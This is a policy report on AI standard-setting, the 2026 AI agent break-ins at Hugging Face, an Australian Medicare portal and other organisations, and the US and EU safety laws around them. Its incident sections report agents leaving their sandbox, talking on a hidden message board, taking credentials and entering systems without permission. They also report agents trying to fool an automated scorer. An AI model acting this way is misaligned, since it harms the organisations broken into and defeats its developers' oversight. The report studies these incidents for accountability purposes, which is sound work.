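In the same reply, the Commission accepted that most participants came from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical work. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that a March 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

Both counts may be accurate. If the questionnaire treated consultants as independents, that alone might explain the difference, because the corporate share in the campaigners' list is 38 per cent without consultants. The membership may also have changed, or some members may not have answered. Outsiders can't tell which, because viewing the questionnaire's results requires a login from CEN-CENELEC.

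The standards bodies have not published their own count. JTC 21's secretariat did not answer the campaigners' request for a list of members. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, did give the campaigners an interview, and agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and the trade unions' newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

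A headcount is a poor guide to influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work closely and at most five write the text. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office, so agreement among its own employees can look like broad agreement across Europe. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar arguments and turned out to "have the same line manager".

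The Commission opposes applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because members would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies. This is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but not to hide them. Without excluding anyone, CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer and require consultants to name the clients who pay for their committee work.

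### Attempts to widen participation

EU law gives four kinds of interest a right to take part in European standard-setting. Each has an organisation that receives EU money:

- Small Business Standards, for small companies, gets about €1.65 million a year.
- ANEC, for consumers, gets €1.37 million.
- ECOS, for the environment, gets €833,000.
- ETUC, for workers, gets €366,000.

These sums pay for work on every kind of product, so only a fraction goes to AI. None of the four can vote on a draft.

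They do have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning. Non-profit participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving protections for people's rights, although one had waited nine months for access to documents.

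Newcomers have made less progress in the national delegations, which vote. Campaigners counted 4 per cent of the members of France's AI committee and two of the 89 on Britain's as coming from civil society. Access is even harder at the international level, because the four EU-funded groups have no automatic right to join SC 42. Company experts who attend both the international and European committees can shape an international text before a consumer group first sees it in Europe.

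Outsiders can at least follow the work more easily now. The AI Standards Hub describes a free website that tracks the status and target date of each AI Act standard. Previously, people had to attend committee meetings or piece the information together.

### Why leave standards to experts?

A legislator may decide that a face recognition system must be accurate, but engineers know more about how many photographs a fair test requires and how lighting affects the result. A shared test method also lets buyers compare products and saves companies from designing a new test for every country.

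In standards work, consensus usually means that no important group has a sustained objection. This requires more than a majority but less than unanimity, and it gives participants a reason to answer objections. The fight over ISO/IEC 42001 supports this view. A well-resourced group wanted the international standard but did not get its way after other experts showed that it did not fit the law. Critics rarely give the committee credit for this outcome.

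Technical experts can settle some questions much better than others. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly rejects 1 per cent of one ethnic group and 3 per cent of another. Engineers can establish whether the difference is real or results from testing too few people, but they have no special authority to decide whether a threefold gap is acceptable at a border crossing. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, which takes part in the standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that letting standards bodies handle the details "has some advantage", but that private organisations should not decide questions of fundamental rights.

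Standards writers often specify a process to avoid choosing a limit. A standard might require a company to look for bias, record what it finds and take steps to reduce it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned that a company could complete every step and still have a harmful system. The legislature could instead set the limit and ask the experts how to measure it.

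### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has no public procedure for setting standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is an American non-profit whose members fund it through fees and govern it through their representatives. Only companies that develop frontier models can join, which excludes universities, trade unions and business customers.

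The Forum publishes short briefs and technical reports on topics such as what a safety framework should contain and how to test models for biological risks. It also helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, with money from its founders and philanthropists. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, much of which they have good reason to keep confidential.

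Outsiders can read the Forum's finished reports and the annual tax return that American law requires it to make public. The Forum has no general duty to publish drafts, invite comments or record how its members voted. Suppose five members want a report to recommend a fixed limit on dangerous test results, and the sixth objects. The report might then advise companies only to "consider" a limit, and readers would not know that the other five had wanted something stricter. JTC 21 also keeps its debates private, but it must show the public a draft, and people outside the industry can get a seat.

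The Forum doesn't need all of JTC 21's procedures, because its reports have no legal effect and nobody gets a certificate for following them. It can also publish advice without waiting for dozens of countries to vote. But its advice could become more important if the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models. According to Shrishak, drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so whoever already has a policy can shape the draft's structure. The Forum's members would arrive with several years of agreed text. Most outsiders would first see the draft at the enquiry stage, when its structure would be hard to change.

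## How did the public learn of the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

In the two best-documented cases, the victim told the public before the AI developer did. Hugging Face announced in July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. In September, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal three months earlier. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins itself, but three to four months after the first one.

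Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, sometimes for days. In each case, agents entered other organisations' systems while a developer was training or testing them. The developer held most of the evidence and decided when to share it, except where the law required it to report serious incidents.

### How long each disclosure took

A dash marks a missing date.

| Whose agents, and where | Break-in | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Public learned | Days from break-in to public |
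|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 5 (10 until OpenAI's statement) |
| OpenAI, at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister | 98 |
| Anthropic, at three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July, from Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
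| Google, at three companies | May | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI was slow for different reasons in its two cases. At Hugging Face, it took nine days to recognise that its agents were involved, then told the victim the same day and the public a day later. In the Medicare case, it took up to 55 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it to the agency concerned. The Australian government then took 14 days to tell the public. (The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so some of these figures could be a day shorter.)

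The evidence on the other two companies is thinner. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language article from bzh.life, states that a Google Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's cases began in April.

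The UK AI Security Institute was much faster. In early August it reported on test runs from late July, less than three weeks earlier. But it had run those tests itself, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching through months of old records. The institute also had no product to protect. Its speed shows that a short first report can come out quickly once somebody has noticed a problem. Its fuller review with Anthropic of a July test of Mythos 5 took until 23 October.

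### How OpenAI found out about Hugging Face

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. eSecurity Planet reported in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* that the company did not yet know which model was behind it.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructed this sequence from a talk OpenAI gave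 at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI confirmed it in a technical report three weeks later.

If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI would still have found the credentials and might have worked out the rest, but without Hugging Face's evidence. The public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to tell it about the intrusion.

OpenAI could have acted earlier. According to its technical report:

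- around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to
- on 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop
- on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, which they shut down that day
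- on 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

The incident response managers did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepted that some could have prompted an earlier response. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these episodes, because outsiders had little chance of discovering an alert that staff had decided was no reason to stop the test.

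OpenAI's first statement was less informative. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This was accurate about the activity on OpenAI's own network, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had traced the attack on Hugging Face by itself. OpenAI did not mention the alert of 27 June in the statement.

### The email to Services Australia

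Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal holds statistics about the scheme, not patients' records. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the model could not get the information it needed for the task, it entered parts of the system closed to the public.

OpenAI found the intrusion after the Hugging Face incident prompted a review of its agents' past activity. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not yet found it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and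 saw the message about 36 hours later.

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later said it had planned to finish investigating before briefing the agencies in detail, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings. OpenAI could have sent a warning in August and labelled it as unconfirmed, although checking first is sensible because a false alarm wastes the victim's time.

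The notice was also inaccurate, despite the extra weeks. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a public account quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A security team that trusted the email might have left some credentials unchanged, which can let an intruder back in. In both the email and the public account, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

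The Australian government was slow too. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The messages also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

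The government's first public account was also too reassuring about three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents had visited. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A few days later, OpenAI said that its agents had obtained configuration data and logs from a New South Wales crime statistics service, and had tried unsuccessfully to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

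OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), four days after the prime minister's announcement. It promised to set up a task force with independent experts, and sent an executive to appear before a parliamentary committee, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The government began its own review, which was to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Parliament's documents have since given outsiders a much more precise timeline than OpenAI's apology did. They became public because a senator asked for them, and they covered the case because the victim was a government agency. A private company would not normally have to release its emails.

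### What METR and Redwood could establish

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

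The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to the test they had been set, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have stopped agents whose real aim was to deceive the scorer.

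The evidence for these findings improved during the investigation. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell from them what share of the agents had joined in. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small parts missing.

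AI agents did much of the reading, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out. They tried to check its work by hand, which was difficult because the agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis.

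The scope was a bigger limitation. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that last week, 7 to 13 July, as the period under review. Either way, the investigators could not assess several important matters:

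- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were adequate.

The dates excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Readers therefore have independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but must rely on OpenAI's own account for much of how its staff responded.

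The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for more extensive investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's repairs would work. METR acknowledged that these could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation did that well, but OpenAI set the limits of an inquiry into its own failure, which no airline can do after a crash. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, made the same comparison, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the terms, and suggested legally requiring companies to accept an investigation after a sufficiently severe incident.

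### What employees can add

Employees can know things that victims and invited evaluators would not see, such as who received an alert and why nothing happened. Nine OpenAI researchers also helped the investigators by speaking with them in some depth.

Confidentiality terms limit what staff can say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after *Vox* reported them. Ordinary confidentiality rules remain, for a legitimate reason: a safety researcher may know how to get round a model's safeguards or how a competitor could copy the model.

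California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on critical risks for reporting a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Its list of protected recipients does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. An employee who believes an evaluator has received a misleading dataset therefore takes a greater personal risk by telling the evaluator than by telling the state's attorney general, although the evaluator could probably check the claim faster.

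The danger of informal contact became clear in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In its first statement, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

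Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

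OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and did not want to argue about individual cases in public.

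Both sides connect the dismissals with how the researchers handled information, and at least two of the researchers say OpenAI mentioned their contact with outside groups. They disagree about whether that contact broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason for the dismissals. Settling this would require the messages to METR, the policy in force at the time, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same. OpenAI's public statements include none of this. An employer may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but withholding this evidence also prevents outsiders from testing OpenAI's defence.

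The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, among others. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and to preserve the ability to monitor its models, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed with both requests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR, but in November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. Those agreements do not establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

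Even if OpenAI was right about all three, employees who read that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, and cannot find out what he did wrong, may reasonably decide to say as little as possible to the next investigator. A developer could reduce this effect by giving staff written rules on what they may tell evaluators, and by letting an independent person review any dismissal involving contact with evaluators.

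### How many incidents stayed hidden?

The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. On 28 July, OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised access, according to Geo News. OpenAI pointed out that a notice does not always mean that an agent reached confidential information, so the two statements may not be counting the same thing. Still, anyone relying on the July statement would have badly underestimated how many organisations OpenAI would eventually contact.

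An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI agent and decides to disclose it. Hugging Face noticed its break-in but could not identify the model involved. Services Australia learned of its break-in from OpenAI, which had searched its old records because of the Hugging Face incident. A developer with no publicised incident may never have done a similar search.

Researchers in other fields can sometimes estimate a hidden total from two overlapping lists. Suppose developers search their records and find 100 break-ins, victims separately find 20, and 10 cases are on both lists. The developers have then found half of the victims' cases. If they found the same share of all break-ins, the total would be about 200 (100 × 20 ÷ 10). If only two cases were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000.

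The method works only if a case's appearance on one list does not affect its chance of appearing on the other. The 2026 incidents do not meet this condition, because one victim's announcement helped to start OpenAI's search. Large, disruptive break-ins are also more likely to appear on both lists, while quiet ones could be missing from both, which would make the estimate too low. The public also has neither list, because OpenAI has given a rough total but no full list of the organisations it contacted, and victims often have reasons to keep quiet.

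For the same reason, the number of disclosed incidents is a poor basis for ranking developers. OpenAI may have more known cases because its agents misbehaved more often, because it ran more of them, or because it searched more thoroughly after July. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many agent runs each company had searched, what it looked for, and how often it found break-ins planted to test the search.

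## What changes when the law relies on company-run processes?

Under California's SB 53 and similar laws, a frontier developer can face a penalty for breaking safety rules that it wrote itself. Authorities can penalize a developer for breaking a purely voluntary promise only through general laws against deception. But even under the new laws, the developer still chooses the rules, is the first to interpret them and can rewrite them, and few of the laws provide for outside inspection.

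### Publish and follow

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The company decides which tests to run, which results count as dangerous and what to do about them. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow its framework or misleads people about whether it has.

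Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside teams will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer releases a model after only one team has tested it, the state can allege a breach. If the framework instead promised outside tests "where appropriate", the developer could use no outside team and still argue that it had complied. The developer could also keep the original promise but change "two" to "one" before the release, publish its reasons, and comply with the new version.

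California's legislators softened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the amendments, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the amended bill, companies no longer have to publish assessments of models they use only internally. Instead, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Earlier proposals also required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

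California's expert advisers had recommended more verification than SB 53 requires. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called for a "trust but verify" approach, with robust ways to check companies' safety claims independently. SB 53 makes more information public and protects some employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require developers to undergo outside audits.

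Gallagher notes that New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, makes a reasonable case for this kind of law. He argues that legislators can't define the best safety practices while the technology is changing so fast, so it helps that SB 53 prescribes so little. SB 53 was also what California could pass. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that he had worked to produce one that was "meaningful and impactful" and that Newsom would sign.

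A company can limit its legal exposure by choosing which document the law covers. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from that policy, which, on Gallagher's account, the law had never required it to follow.

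### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came a few weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do.

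The dispute was about two tables in OpenAI's framework. The first has a row for High cybersecurity capability. Its safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risk description beside it refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The second table's row for long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model also has High capability in any of the framework's main risk categories.

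The Midas Project read the safeguards column on its own, so a High rating and large-scale internal use were enough to trigger the requirement. OpenAI read the two columns together. On that reading, if the danger arises only when a model combines hacking skill with long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy doesn't need the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify the intended meaning in future.

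The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. On OpenAI's reading, the first table's requirement adds very little, because the second table already covers any model that combines High capability with long-range autonomy. Still, the wording was not perfectly clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but qualified this with "probably".

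Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, somebody had to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated any, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for the ability. Other results in the card were mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But when Irregular, an AI security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

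OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project was right that the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI had largely conceded that it didn't have them.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and has announced no finding about this model. The exemption for good-faith statements might have protected OpenAI's claim of compliance even if a court had rejected the company's reading of the framework. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

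The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). The attack involved different models, so it does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it weakened the defence OpenAI could use for later models.

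SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Developers have 15 days to notify the state of a "critical safety incident", but according to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

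### Laws that add an outside check

Several newer laws and bills provide for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority designates or licenses to assess AI systems. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a similar system, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

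The table draws mainly on a comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, which covers the rules as of October 2026. It mentions no outside source of payment, so companies will probably pay for their own assessments. A dash means the comparison gives no rule on that point.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers have an assessment? | Who selects the assessor? | Who pays? | Who licenses assessors? | Who hears the result? |
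|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Probably the developer | No named body | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | A company that wants an assessment | Probably the company | Government Operations Agency, which designates IVOs and registers AI auditors | – |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026, as a pilot | No | – | Probably the company | Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five IVOs | Possibly a court, if the company uses the result in a civil case |
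| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months for very large developers | – | Probably the developer | Department of Commerce | – |

Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits. Its law, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for the audit. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. But developers choose their own auditors and can replace them the following year, so the law doesn't solve the problem of auditor selection.

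The Illinois audit also covers only whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. If the framework is vague, an auditor can honestly confirm that the developer followed it. Gallagher makes this objection about Anthropic's compliance document, which requires so little that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. An annual audit could also come too late to affect a release. If a developer released a model in February and the audit took place in December, customers would have used it for ten months before anyone outside the company checked whether the release had followed the rules.

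California instead regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 directs the state to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 2028, based on their expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. These laws could help a hospital or an insurer choose a competent assessor, but a developer that expects a bad result can still decline an assessment.

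In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for an assessment and passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so it may be able to use the result in its defence if somebody sues over harm from the system. This might persuade a cautious company to pay for a check it would otherwise skip. The quality of the check also matters much more, because a lenient assessor could make it harder for an injured person to prove their case.

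Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the assessor examined. For example, an IVO might approve a recruitment program in March, and the developer might replace the underlying model in June. If the program rejected an applicant in July and the applicant sued for discrimination, the March assessment would provide little evidence about the version that rejected them. The researchers also object that most of these laws concentrate on catastrophes, although people encounter many smaller harms from AI in everyday use.

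Congress has not passed either of the two federal proposals that Kalkar and colleagues discuss. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop standards for the assessments. The other proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Honest evaluators could publish damaging reports without fear of ruinous lawsuits, but the protection would also cover careless evaluators. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which makes the future of the state schemes uncertain. President Trump has already signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

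### The European route

EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to, for example, public health or safety. A developer that signs the Code of Practice writes its own safety framework, much as it would in California, but must include more specific steps. A developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the European Commission another way.

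The Code's rule on outside testing is firmer than the "as appropriate" in companies' own policies. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code allows two main exceptions:

- The developer can show that, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.
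- The developer looked for qualified evaluators in good time and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions make some sense. Repeating a full evaluation for a model that poses no new danger would waste scarce expertise, and a rule that nobody could satisfy would be pointless. But the developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies. The second could apply often, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

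The EU differs from California mainly in what the regulator can do if it doubts a developer's account. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

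These powers let the Commission examine more than a company's documents. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, it could obtain the model and test its autonomy directly. It is hard to predict how thoroughly the Commission will do this, because the powers were only about four months old in December 2026.

### Broken promises as deception

To treat a broken safety promise as deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers who interpreted it reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

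Suppose a developer advertises that independent experts test every model before release, then releases one without such a test. The first element is easy to prove if the records exist. The second is probably easy too, because "every model" has a plain meaning. The developer might contest the third by arguing that customers chose the product for its price and had never heard of the tests. A bank that demanded proof of testing before signing a contract would be a much better witness than a user of a free chatbot.

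A vague promise would be harder to enforce, for the same reason as under SB 53. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company risks heavy penalties if it violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated it. Enforcement can therefore be slow, but it can eventually turn a company's promise into a legal obligation.

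The FTC is investigating dangers that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers may pose to consumers, according to Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. It was still open in early October and could end without a formal accusation.

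California has gone further under its own consumer law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

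Any penalties will depend on how a court counts violations. The state cites more than 80 occasions on which, by OpenAI's account, the company lost control of agents during testing. If each counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, 80 incidents would lead to $400,000 in penalties (80 × 2 × $2,500 per violation). If the court instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, one million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

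According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. If other developers had similar incidents, that could be a good reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

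Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, it would impose the kind of outside check that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

### Can paperwork become proof of compliance?

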